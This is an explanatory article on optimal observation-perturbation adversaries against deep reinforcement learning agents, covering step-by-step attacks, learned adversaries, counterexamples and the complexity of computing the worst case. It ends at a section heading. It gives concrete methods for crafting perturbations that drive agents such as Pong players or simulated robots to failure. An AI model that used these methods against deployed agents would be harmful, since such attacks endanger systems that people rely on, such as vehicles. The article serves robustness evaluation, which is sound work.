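# Why the optimal adversary for a reinforcement learning agent is hard to find

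## What is an optimal adversary for a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for the results, and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Researchers have used the method to produce agents that play Atari games and Go better than people do, and others that walk, grasp objects and drive. These agents usually choose their actions with a neural network, and a change to the network's input too small for a person to notice can completely alter its output. An adversary is a rule for making such changes, step after step, to worsen the agent's performance. The optimal adversary is the one that does the most harm within a fixed limit on the size of the changes.

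### The agent and its return

In the video game Pong, for example, two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen. When one player misses the ball, the other scores a point, and the game ends when either player reaches 21. An agent's final margin, its score minus its opponent's, therefore lies between −21 and +21.

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. A state $s$ is a complete description of the situation, which in Pong means the positions and motion of the ball and paddles. An action $a$ is a move open to the agent, in Pong up, down or no movement. A transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives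 +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a point won immediately.

The agent's policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, which in Pong is one game. The value of a state is the discounted return that the agent can expect from there on:

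$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The expectation averages over randomness in both the game and the policy's choices. Theorists work with discounted returns, but experimenters tend to report undiscounted scores. For example, Huang, Papernot and colleagues averaged total scores over ten episodes in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). An adversary that is optimal for one measure may be slightly suboptimal for the other.

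In Pong, Huang and colleagues fed their agents' networks the last four screen images in grayscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. That comes to 28,224 numbers per step. Papers on attacks usually write $s$ for both the true situation and the numbers that describe it. An adversary changes the numbers without changing the situation, so the numbers no longer describe it accurately.

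### Changing what the victim observes

The agent under attack, called the victim, has finished training, and its policy stays fixed. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Policies* that this assumption is realistic because operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

At each step of the attack, the environment is in state $s$, and the adversary, a function $h$, replaces the victim's observation $s$ with $h(s)$. The victim draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid h(s))$, but the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state $s$. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. An error in the coordinates does not move the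 car, but a route that is safe from the reported position may run into a wall from the real one. The adversary can therefore do harm only by changing the victim's actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey, notes that a perturbation that doesn't change the victim's decision has no effect on the rest of the episode.

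With no limit on the changes the problem would be trivial, since the adversary could simply blank out the screen. So $h(s)$ must lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of $s$, and this $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most work on the subject uses the $\ell_\infty$ distance (read "l-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single number in the observation:

$$\|h(s)-s\|_\infty=\max_i\,|h(s)_i-s_i|\le\epsilon$$

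An ordinary digital image stores the brightness of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\epsilon=1/255$, the adversary can change a pixel at level 120 to anything from 119 to 121. It can change every pixel by that much at the same time, and it has the full budget again at the next step.

Many attacks need less than this. Huang and colleagues found that $\epsilon=0.001$, a quarter of one brightness level, often cut the victim's return by half or more. Rounding to whole levels would erase such a small change, so the attack works only if the adversary can alter the numbers after they are converted from the stored image. The victim's sensitivity to these changes is still a defect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no good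 reason to respond to differences smaller than the precision of its input, and the same is true of a policy.

The attack also depends on how distance is measured. When Huang and colleagues limited the sum of all the changes instead of the largest one, their method changed only a few pixels and, in one Pong frame, drew a false ball below the real one.

### What "optimal" means

Write $H_\epsilon$ for the set of all functions $h$ that respect the budget in every state, and $\pi_h$ for the policy that the victim in effect follows under attack, so that $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)=\pi(\cdot\mid h(s))$. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, define an optimal adversary as a function $h^*$ for which

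$$h^*\in\arg\min_{h\in H_\epsilon}V^{\pi_h}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The optimal adversary $h^*$ reduces the victim's value as far as any rule within the budget can, from every starting state. The resulting value at the starting state $s$, $V^{\pi_{h^*}}(s)$, is the victim's worst-case return.

A single adversary can be optimal for every state because what it feeds the victim in one state does not restrict what it may feed the victim in the next. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed victim, the search for $h^*$ is itself a Markov decision process (the adversary's decision process), whose solution is optimal from all states. Their analysis assumes that the adversary follows one fixed rule that depends only on the current state. They left adversaries with memory to later work.

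The minimum is over adversaries, but the value being minimised is an average over chance. A worst-case return of −5 in Pong would mean an average margin of −5 under the most harmful rule, and single games could end lower. Because the value counts all reward until the end of the episode, an optimal adversary may pass up a small mistake now to lead the victim into a worse position later. A step-by-step attack, which optimises some measure of damage at each step separately, cannot plan this way. $h^*$ is defined for a particular victim, environment and budget, so it may be a mediocre attack once the victim is retrained.

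### Attacks through other channels

An attack on actions changes the command after the victim has issued it, so that a car told to steer at one angle steers at a slightly different one. An attack on rewards happens during training, because a finished agent no longer uses the reward function. The attacker falsifies the rewards so that the agent learns a bad policy. An attack on the environment alters the true state or how it evolves, for instance by changing the speed of the surrounding cars or the friction of the floor. An opposing player can only make moves that the shared environment allows. Gleave and colleagues trained one such player to stop a simulated humanoid runner. The opponent never stood up, but the sight of its contorted body disrupted the runner's behavior, and it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent.

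The same authors object to the idea of attacking observations directly. A pedestrian can affect what a car's camera records only by moving around in front of it, and cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. This seems right for most human attackers. Measurement error still gives a reason to study $h$, since Zhang and colleagues interpret the set of allowed perturbations as the possible errors of a sensor. If an engineer knows that a sensor is never off by more than $\epsilon$, the worst-case return is a lower bound on the victim's expected performance. The bound may be very pessimistic, because it also covers patterns of error that no real sensor would produce.

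### Access to the victim, and the case for the worst case

In a white-box attack, the adversary's designer has the victim's network, including its parameters and gradients (the derivatives that measure how the output responds to each input number). Sun and colleagues assume this access, but their attacker does not know the environment's transition function and has to learn about it by observation. In a black-box attack, the designer can only observe or query the victim. One option is to train a substitute agent on the same game and compute perturbations against it, which may also work on the victim. Huang and colleagues found that attacks grew weaker as the attacker knew less. A substitute trained with the victim's algorithm worked better than one trained with a different algorithm, and full access worked better than either. In most of their games, even the weakest attack significantly reduced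 the victim's performance.

The definition of the optimal adversary $h^*$ does not depend on how much access its designer has to the agent, or on whether anyone can compute it. Less access only makes $h^*$ harder to find. Evaluators who test their own agents usually have the agent's network and can make full use of it.

Testing an agent with random noise takes much less computation than optimising an attack, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes uniform noise as a baseline beside its optimised attacks. But noise is nearly useless as a guide to the worst case. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected a Pong agent and that severe harm took about 0.05, whereas perturbations computed from the network's gradients succeeded at the far lower levels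 tested, 0.001 and 0.005. In experiments by Sun and colleagues with a budget of 0.0002, a Pong agent scored a perfect 21 both without interference and under random noise, but −21 under their attack. A RoadRunner agent's score fell from about 46,000 points to about 45,000 under noise, and to zero under the attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. Random shifts mostly cancel, and their expected effect is zero. For the 28,224 inputs of a Pong agent and equal-sized weights, the aligned shift moves the output roughly 300 times as far as uniform noise typically does. A deep network is not linear, but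 they argue that it behaves linearly enough for the comparison to hold. The harmful directions are therefore a tiny share of all directions, and an average over random ones will almost never include them.

The worst-case return is not the right measure for every purpose, and how meaningful it is depends on the adversary's perturbation budget. Schott and colleagues warn that a broad set of perturbations includes highly unrealistic scenarios, and that an agent trained to handle all of them tends towards a useless policy that picks all actions with equal probability.

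### From the first attacks to the search for the strongest

Attacks on neural network policies date from 2017, a few years after researchers discovered the same weakness in image classifiers. Huang and colleagues described their study as the first to test a trained agent on perturbed inputs, but Kos and Song had independently done much the same and submitted their work to the same workshop. Both studies borrowed their perturbations from image classification. Over the next three years, others refined when to attack and which action to induce, and Zhang and colleagues gave the first formal account of the strongest possible attack in 2020. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned this theory into a practical attack by training the adversary with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement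 Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on observations, environments, actions, rewards and model parameters, and lists attacks on observations among the most extensively studied.

Sun and colleagues (2021; published 2022) divide the problem of finding the optimal adversary into two difficulties, judging whether a given attack is the strongest possible and finding the strongest one efficiently. In their Pong experiment, four step-by-step attacks on the same agent, each with a budget of 0.0002, left average scores of −14, −10, 14 and 15. An evaluator who had run only the last attack would have reported a fairly robust agent. The score under any attack is an upper bound on the worst-case return, but it doesn't show how much lower that return might be. Here the worst case is known because their own attack, PA-AD, reached −21, the lowest possible score in Pong. In simulated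 robot tasks, where returns can fall far below zero, there is no comparable minimum to check against.

SA-RL, the end-to-end learned adversary of 2021, is trained on exactly the right objective and would find $h^*$ given unlimited training. But it must choose a whole altered image at every step, which makes it slow to train. In the same experiment, with as many training steps as PA-AD, it reduced the victim's score only to 20, one point lower than random noise did.

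## Why does doing the most damage at each step miss the strongest attack?

The four step-by-step attacks in that Pong experiment need no training. At each step, the attacker uses the victim's network and the current observation to calculate how changing each input number would affect some measure of damage, then shifts the numbers to increase it. The return depends on the whole episode, so the attacker has to use a substitute that it can compute at that step. The attacks differ mainly in which substitute they use.

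Several of them use the action value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. This is the return the victim can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its own policy with no interference:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

A deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of agent in that Pong experiment, estimates this number for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

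### Measures of damage at a single step

In the formulas below, $\tilde s$ stands for any observation within the budget. The oldest attack makes the victim's best action, $a^+$, as unlikely as possible:

$$h(s)\in\arg\min_{\tilde s}\;\pi(a^{+}\mid\tilde s)\qquad\text{(MinBest)}$$

Huang and colleagues introduced the attack, and Sun and colleagues named it. Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim plays well and took $a^+$ to be its most probable action. A DQN agent takes its highest-valued action with probability 1, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves that probability at 1, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Huang and colleagues therefore used the softmax function, for the attack only, to convert the agent's value estimates into probabilities, with higher estimates getting higher probabilities.

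MinBest carries over the logic of attacks on image classifiers, where any wrong label counts as a success. In a game, one wrong action may lose a point and another may be harmless. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected that making the best action less likely need not make the worst one more likely. They proposed to raise the probability of the worst action, $a^-$, which they defined as the one with the lowest action value:

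$$h(s)\in\arg\max_{\tilde s}\;\pi(a^{-}\mid\tilde s),\quad a^{-}\in\arg\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\qquad\text{(MaxWorst)}$$

They called this attack optimal and proved a theorem to support the claim, but the theorem covers only a single state. It shows that minimising their loss function maximises the probability of $a^-$ in that state.

A close relative takes all the actions into account and minimises their average value:

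$$h(s)\in\arg\min_{\tilde s}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\qquad\text{(MinQ)}$$

For a victim that always takes one definite action, MinQ and MaxWorst coincide whenever the adversary can induce the worst action.

MinQ also works when actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints. The attacker then follows the gradient of $Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(\tilde s))$, in which the agent chooses its action from the false observation $\tilde s$ but the action is evaluated in the true state $s$. Zhang and colleagues found that the original gradient formula used the false observation in both places, and that the corrected version worked better. A similar mistake weakens an attack on agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm for robot control that learns state values but no action values. The attack searches for the false observation with the lowest state value. That observation describes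 a bad situation, but the action it prompts may be good in the real one. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking forward, this attack lowered the return only from 4,620 to 4,589.

The same authors' remedy, Robust Sarsa, is MinQ with a value function that the attacker trains separately by watching the victim act. The attacker fits a network $Q_\theta$ by minimising

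$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q_\theta(s_i',a_i')-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\,\text{near}\,a_i}\big[Q_\theta(s_i,\hat a)-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum is Sarsa, a standard learning rule that trains each estimate to match the reward $r_i$ that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The second sum penalises estimates that jump when the action changes slightly, because a false dip in the estimate would send the attack in a useless direction. On Walker2d, the agent's return under attack was 2,225 without the second sum and 914 with it. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the figures were 2,757 and 779. But the penalty weakened the attack on an ordinary PPO agent for the Humanoid robot, where the return was 716 without it and 1,036 with it.

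Zhang and colleagues also proposed an attack that uses no values at all. It moves the victim's action probabilities as far as possible from where they would have been:

$$h(s)\in\arg\max_{\tilde s}\;D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big)\qquad\text{(MaxDiff, also called MAD)}$$

$D$ measures the difference between two distributions. One choice is the total variation distance, which for two actions is the change in the probability of either one. The motive for using $D$ is a theorem that limits the loss of value under the optimal adversary to a constant times the largest total variation distance that the budget allows. The theorem implies that the victim's return hardly falls if its behavior hardly changes, but not that the largest change in behavior does the most harm. The constant is also large, about 19,800 with $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1. No attack can reduce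 the victim's return by more than 200 in that case, so the theorem is informative only when the probabilities change by about one percentage point or less.

### A two-decision example

Suppose an episode has at most two decisions and rewards are not discounted. In state $s_1$, action $a_1$ gives no reward and leads to state $s_2$, while action $a_2$ gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. In $s_2$, $a_1$ gives a reward of 10, $a_2$ gives −10, and both end the episode. The victim picks $a_1$ with probability 0.5 in $s_1$ and 0.9 in $s_2$. The adversary can change the observation to raise or lower either probability by up to 0.4, but never above 1.

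Without an attack, $s_2$ is worth $0.9\times10+0.1\times(-10)=8$ to the victim. The clean return from $s_1$ is therefore $0.5\times8+0.5\times5=6.5$.

In $s_1$, action $a_1$ has a value of 8 and $a_2$ a value of 5, so $a_1$ is the best action and MinBest cuts its probability from 0.5 to 0.1. (The victim gives both actions the same probability here, so "best" has to mean the action with the highest value.) In $s_2$, the attack cuts the probability of $a_1$ from 0.9 to 0.5, which lowers the value of $s_2$ to $0.5\times10+0.5\times(-10)=0$. The return is $0.1\times0+0.9\times5=4.5$. MinQ and MaxWorst make the same two changes, as does Robust Sarsa if its learned values are accurate.

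MinBest steers the victim away from the one state where the attack could do serious harm. The optimal adversary instead raises the probability of $a_1$ in $s_1$ to 0.9, then attacks in $s_2$ exactly as MinBest does. The return is $0.9\times0+0.1\times5=0.5$.

In $s_1$, lowering the probability of $a_1$ to 0.1 and raising it to 0.9 both give a total variation distance of 0.4, so MaxDiff leaves the agent with either 4.5 or 0.5, depending on how it breaks the tie.

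| Attack | Probability of $a_1$ in $s_1$ | Probability of $a_1$ in $s_2$ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| MinBest, MaxWorst, MinQ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| MaxDiff (total variation) | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 or 0.5 |
| Optimal adversary | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In practice MaxDiff usually maximises a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite when an action that the victim sometimes takes becomes impossible. It also gives a tie in $s_1$. In $s_2$ it favours making $a_1$ certain, which guarantees the victim 10. If the tie in $s_1$ is broken towards $a_1$, the attack would raise the victim's return from 6.5 to 9.5.

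Whether MinBest is optimal also depends on the adversary's budget, which is the most it can shift each probability. With a budget of 0.15 or less, $s_2$ remains worth at least 5 under attack, and MinBest is optimal. Above 0.15 MinBest is no longer optimal, and above 0.325 it gets weaker as the budget grows. At 0.5 it leaves the victim a return of 5, while the optimal adversary leaves −2. An optimal adversary can always leave extra budget unused, so if a victim's score rises with the budget by more than chance would explain, the attack is not optimal.

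### What the counterexamples prove

The example puts numbers into a construction from the appendix of Sun and colleagues' paper. Write $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for the victim's probabilities of choosing $a_1$ in the two states, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the largest shifts, $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards in $s_2$, and $r_3$ for the reward for stopping in $s_1$. MinBest fails when

$$\beta_2r_1+(1-\beta_2)r_2\;>\;r_3\;>\;(\beta_2-\delta_2)r_1+(1-\beta_2+\delta_2)r_2.$$

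On the left is the value of $s_2$ without an attack, and on the right its value under attack. In the example the condition reads $8>5>0$. The optimal adversary's return minus MinBest's is

$$2\delta_1\big[(\beta_2-\delta_2)r_1+(1-\beta_2+\delta_2)r_2-r_3\big]=0.8\times(0-5)=-4,$$

which matches the drop from 4.5 to 0.5. The printed proof has $r_2$ where the first $r_1$ should stand, both in the right-hand side of the condition and in this difference. Taken literally, it would give a gap of −12. It also swaps the explanations of two other inequalities. These are slips of the pen, and the argument holds once they are corrected.

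Sun and colleagues say that an attack has an optimal formulation if, for every environment, victim and budget, every solution to its objective is an optimal adversary, so one counterexample is enough to rule this out. For MinBest, they prove that there is a case in which no solution is optimal. For MaxWorst, MinQ and MaxDiff, they claim only that there are cases in which at least one solution is not optimal. The two-decision example gives a stronger result for MinQ, because its only solution there is not optimal. The same can happen with MaxDiff. If the victim picks $a_1$ in $s_1$ with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, there is more room to lower that probability than to raise it, so MaxDiff (measured by total variation) lowers it and leaves the victim 3.5, while the optimal adversary leaves 0.

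The lemmas do not establish how often the attacks fail. They would still be true if MinBest were optimal in every game tested so far. Only experiments can show how large the gap is in practice.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a separate counterexample on a small grid. The victim's route to a reward of +1 and the worst route, which ends in a penalty of −1, both move right from the same square. An attack that always discourages the victim's preferred move makes moving right less likely there, which keeps the victim away from the penalty. The adversary would do better not to attack at that square. Some attacks act only at selected steps, but the paper constructs a second grid where these also fail, because they aim for any wrong action rather than a particular one.

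### Values that assume the attack will stop

The fault common to MaxWorst, MinQ and Robust Sarsa lies in the action values. The victim's value under attack obeys

$$V^{\pi_h}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid h(s))\,Q^{\pi_h}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{\pi_h}$ counts the rewards that will follow if the attack continues. MinQ puts $Q^{\pi}$ in its place, the value of each action if the victim is left in peace from the next step on. In the example, $a_1$ in $s_1$ is worth 8 by that measure, but 0 to a victim that the adversary will attack again in $s_2$.

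MinQ is the right attack for an adversary that can interfere only once. If the attack in $s_1$ were the last, discouraging $a_1$ would leave the victim a return of 5.3, while encouraging it would leave 7.7. A standard result on policy improvement also guarantees that, with exact values, applying MinQ at every step never leaves the victim better off than no attack. MinBest and MaxDiff have no such guarantee.

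A trained agent's value function contains very little information about the worst sequence of actions, although Pattanaik and colleagues argued otherwise. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of one bad action followed by the victim's best efforts to recover, and a competent victim may recover from almost any single mistake. Qiaoben and colleagues call the assumption $Q^{\pi_h}\approx Q^{\pi}$, that the victim's values are about the same with and without the attack, pessimistic from the attacker's point of view because it implies that the attack will achieve little.

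Their alternative assumes that the attack will succeed almost completely. They train a separate agent to collect as little reward as possible, then perturb the victim's observations so that its action probabilities resemble that agent's. In the two-decision example, this pushes the victim toward the right state, since the worst possible player would go to $s_2$ and take the −10. But the method assumes too much when the adversary has little control. If the adversary could shift the probability in $s_2$ by only 0.1, that state would still be worth 6 under attack, and luring the victim there would be a mistake.

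The correct value lies between these extremes and depends on the adversary's later choices, which depend in turn on values further ahead. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that an attacker who knows the victim and the environment can compute the correct value by planning, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

In 2021 experiments on simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues attacked Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Robust Sarsa made both stop moving, which left them with a small positive return, less than a tenth of normal. A learned adversary made them run backwards, for a large negative return. Running backwards takes a coordinated series of movements. When an attack is chosen as if the victim will recover after each step, starting that series appears to have no benefit. However, Robust Sarsa beats learned adversaries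 on some victims.

### How much the shortcut costs in practice

Step-by-step attacks take little computation and are often good enough. MinBest can work with a single gradient calculation per step and no training in the environment. By contrast, Sun and colleagues trained each of their learned adversaries against DQN agents for 5 million frames, nearly as many as the 6 million they used to train the victim. Robust Sarsa is a partial exception, because the attacker has to train a value function and may need several tries. Sun and colleagues report its best results from 30 tries.

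With a large budget, planning may not make an attack any stronger. At $\epsilon=1/255$, about twenty times the budget in the Pong experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that a MinBest-style attack with ten gradient steps drove an ordinary DQN agent to the minimum score of −21. Qiaoben and colleagues, who measured the budget differently, also found that several step-by-step attacks reached −21 in Pong, the same score as their own planned attack. The agent loses every point if its paddle keeps moving the wrong way, so an adversary that controls most of its moves hardly needs to plan ahead.

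Results can be close at small budgets too. In the game Seaquest, Sun and colleagues found that MinBest with an improved optimiser cut a DQN agent's score from 10,650 to 2,337, while PA-AD cut it to 2,304, a difference well within the noise. But in RoadRunner, PA-AD reduced the victim's score to zero, while MinBest left it at about 17,000, MaxDiff at 36,000 and MinQ at 5,800.

More computation does not reliably close such gaps. Qiaoben and colleagues ran three step-by-step attacks on an agent playing the game Qbert, first with one gradient step and then with ten. The extra steps should optimise each attack's objective better, yet all three attacks became weaker. Under MinBest, for example, the agent scored 412 points with ten steps, up from 193 with one. This would be expected if the attacks were optimising the wrong objective, although each figure averages only five games and the researchers'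 own planned attack also became weaker with more steps.

None of these attacks is reliably the strongest. On DQN agents, MinQ was the strongest of the basic three in RoadRunner but far weaker than MinBest in Pong. MaxDiff was usually the weakest against agents trained with another algorithm, A2C, but in Seaquest it reduced one such agent's score to 46, compared with 356 under MinBest. An evaluator who cannot train an adversary should therefore run several step-by-step attacks and keep the lowest score.

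## When can the optimal adversary be computed exactly?

When an environment is small enough to store a value for each state, standard planning methods can compute how much each state is worth to the victim under continued attack. These methods apply because a victim with a fixed policy is part of the environment from the adversary's perspective.

### The adversary's decision process

At each step the adversary controls only the observation $\tilde s$ that it shows, so Zhang and colleagues (2020) merged the victim's choice of action with the environment's response. In the resulting Markov decision process, the state is the true state $s$ and the adversary's "action" is the observation it shows. The probability of reaching $s'$ is

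$$\hat P(s'\mid s,\tilde s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

and the adversary's reward is the victim's expected reward with the sign reversed:

$$\hat R(s,\tilde s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,R(s,a).$$

The paper's own version lets the reward depend on the next state too. It then weights each action's reward by how likely that action was, given where the victim ended up:

$$\hat R(s,\tilde s,s')=-\frac{\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)}$$

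The proof enforces the budget by penalizing the adversary for any observation outside it, with a penalty large enough that violating the budget is never optimal. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, any penalty below −199 is enough, because the adversary can gain at most 99 after a violation and would get at least −100 by staying within the budget. Removing the forbidden observations from the adversary's choices has the same effect.

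Write $W(s)$ for the victim's worst-case return from state $s$. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$W(s)=\min_{\|\tilde s-s\|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')\Big]$$

MinQ does the same minimisation with $V^{\pi}$ in place of $W$. In the two-decision example, we can solve the equation backwards, first for $s_2$ and then for $s_1$.

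Most environments have loops, so there is no last state to start from. The algorithm instead starts with a guess, such as zero everywhere, replaces each state's value with the right-hand side of the equation, and repeats. The values converge to the solution from any starting guess. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, their right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma d$ for any given observation, because the equation multiplies the guess by $\gamma$. Taking the minimum over the same set of observations cannot widen this gap. Each sweep through the states therefore multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, and only one function $W$ can solve the equation. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes at most 66 sweeps with $\gamma=0.9$ and 688 with $\gamma=0.99$.

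In each state, the optimal adversary shows an observation that attains the minimum. This rule is the worst for the agent from every state at once. To prove this, suppose we substitute the values $V^{\pi_h}$ of any other rule $h$ into the right-hand side. The minimum is at most what $h$ achieves, so no value rises. Repeating the update never raises the values either, and they converge to $W$, so $W(s)\le V^{\pi_h}(s)$ for every $s$.

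If the victim has no memory, the adversary can do as well with a fixed rule that depends only on the current state as with any other rule. Choosing observations at random does not help, because the value of a random choice is an average, and an average is never below its lowest member. Memory does not help either, by a standard theorem on Markov decision processes. The minimum always exists when the number of observations is finite, but its existence requires the usual regularity conditions when observations are continuous.

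### A gridworld, and a smaller one

Zhang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the construction on a gridworld, a board on which the victim moves one cell at a time. The victim receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, which ends the game, and −1 for hitting a trap. The discount factor is 0.9. The adversary may shift the victim's observed position by one cell up, down, left or right. The victim walks to the goal without interference, but under the optimal adversary it repeatedly hits a trap and never reaches the goal.

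The paper gives the victim's return under attack as $-\infty$, which is the undiscounted total of a penalty that recurs forever. With the stated discount, the return cannot fall below $-1/(1-0.9)=-10$, and it would equal $-10$ only if the victim hit a trap at every step.

A grid small enough to solve by hand shows how the loop arises. Three cells, X, Y and Z, lie in a row. The goal is directly below Y, and Z is a trap that costs 1 each time the victim enters it. Moving into a wall leaves the victim where it is. The victim plays perfectly, moving right from X, down from Y and left from Z. The adversary may report the true cell or a neighbouring cell in the row.

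In Y, the adversary reports X, so the victim steps right into the trap. In Z, it reports the truth, and the victim walks back to Y. The Bellman equation becomes

$$W(Y)=-1+0.9\,W(Z),\qquad W(Z)=0.9\,W(Y),$$

so $W(Y)=-1/(1-0.81)\approx-5.26$.

| Victim starts in | No attack | MinQ | Optimal adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0 | −4.74 |
| Y | 1.00 | −1.00 | −5.26 |
| Z | 0.90 | 0 | −4.74 |

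MinQ also pushes the victim from Y into the trap, but it then makes a mistake in Z. There, walking back to Y would be worth 0.9 to an unattacked victim, and pushing down against the wall would be worth 0.81. MinQ picks the action with the lower value and reports Y, so the victim pushes against the wall forever and never incurs a second penalty. The optimal adversary lets the victim walk back to Y and attacks it again there.

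The victims in both grids store their policies in exact tables, so neural network errors can't explain their vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues call this vulnerability an intrinsic weakness of the policy. It depends on neighbouring cells having different best moves. A victim that always moved right would be immune to one-cell shifts, but it would not often reach the goal.

### How the cost grows with the problem

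*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* extends the construction to an attacker who can alter any combination of the true state, the observation, the action and the reward. The paper splits each time step into four substeps, in which the attacker may replace the state $s$, then the observation $o$ that the environment generates, then the victim's action $a$, then the reward $r$. The attacker's state at each substep is a record of the time step so far: $s$, then $(s,o)$, then $(s,o,a)$, then $(s,o,a,r)$. The attacker collects its own reward only at the fourth substep. The discount factor per substep is $\gamma^{1/4}$, so that it compounds to $\gamma$ over a full time step.

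The authors call the result a meta-MDP. If $|S|$, $|O|$, $|A|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of states, observations, actions and possible rewards, the meta-MDP has

$$|S|+|S||O|+|S||O||A|+|S||O||A||R|\;\le\;4\,|S||O||A||R|$$

states. (The printed bound lacks the factor of 4, which does not affect the conclusion.) Since known algorithms solve a Markov decision process in time polynomial in its size, an attacker who knows the environment and a memoryless victim can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time. Rewards must take finitely many values if the attacker can alter them. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the victim's policy can learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

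Finding the optimal adversary takes little computation if it attacks only observations. On a 10-by-10 board with five actions and five reportable cells per position, one sweep takes at most $100\times5\times5\times100=250{,}000$ multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

The paper's experiment uses a board of this size. The victim has 20 moves to reach the opposite corner, earns 1 for each move that ends on the goal, and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best score is 3. The attacker may interfere only in two unmonitored regions near the other corners. An optimal attack on observations lowers the score to −100, which means five steps into lava. An optimal attack on actions lowers it to −160. Moving the victim itself lowers the score only to 0, because a victim dropped into lava walks straight out again.

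An optimal attack can sometimes be computed efficiently without listing the states. The same paper proves that if the environment and the victim's policy are both linear, meaning that their probabilities are inner products of known feature vectors, then the meta-MDP is also linear, with at most one extra dimension. Algorithms for linear problems then find optimal attacks efficiently. The merged process of Zhang and colleagues lacks this property because it multiplies the victim's probabilities by the environment's, whereas the meta-MDP keeps them separate by splitting the time step.

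Victims with deep networks are not linear, and for them an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is still impractical. The Pong agents described earlier take in 28,224 brightness values with 256 levels each, so there are about $10^{67{,}970}$ possible inputs. The game can produce only a tiny share of these, but they all count towards $|O|$ because the adversary is free to show the others. Even in a single state, a budget of one brightness level lets each value go up, go down or stay, so one minimisation has to compare roughly $3^{28{,}224}$, or more than $10^{13{,}000}$, images.

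Simulated robots have shorter observations, but the numbers in them are continuous. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers and Ant's has 111. Dividing each number's range into only ten levels would give Hopper 100 billion states and Ant $10^{111}$. For tasks like these, researchers train neural networks on the same decision process, without a guarantee that the resulting adversary is optimal.

### When the budget covers the whole episode

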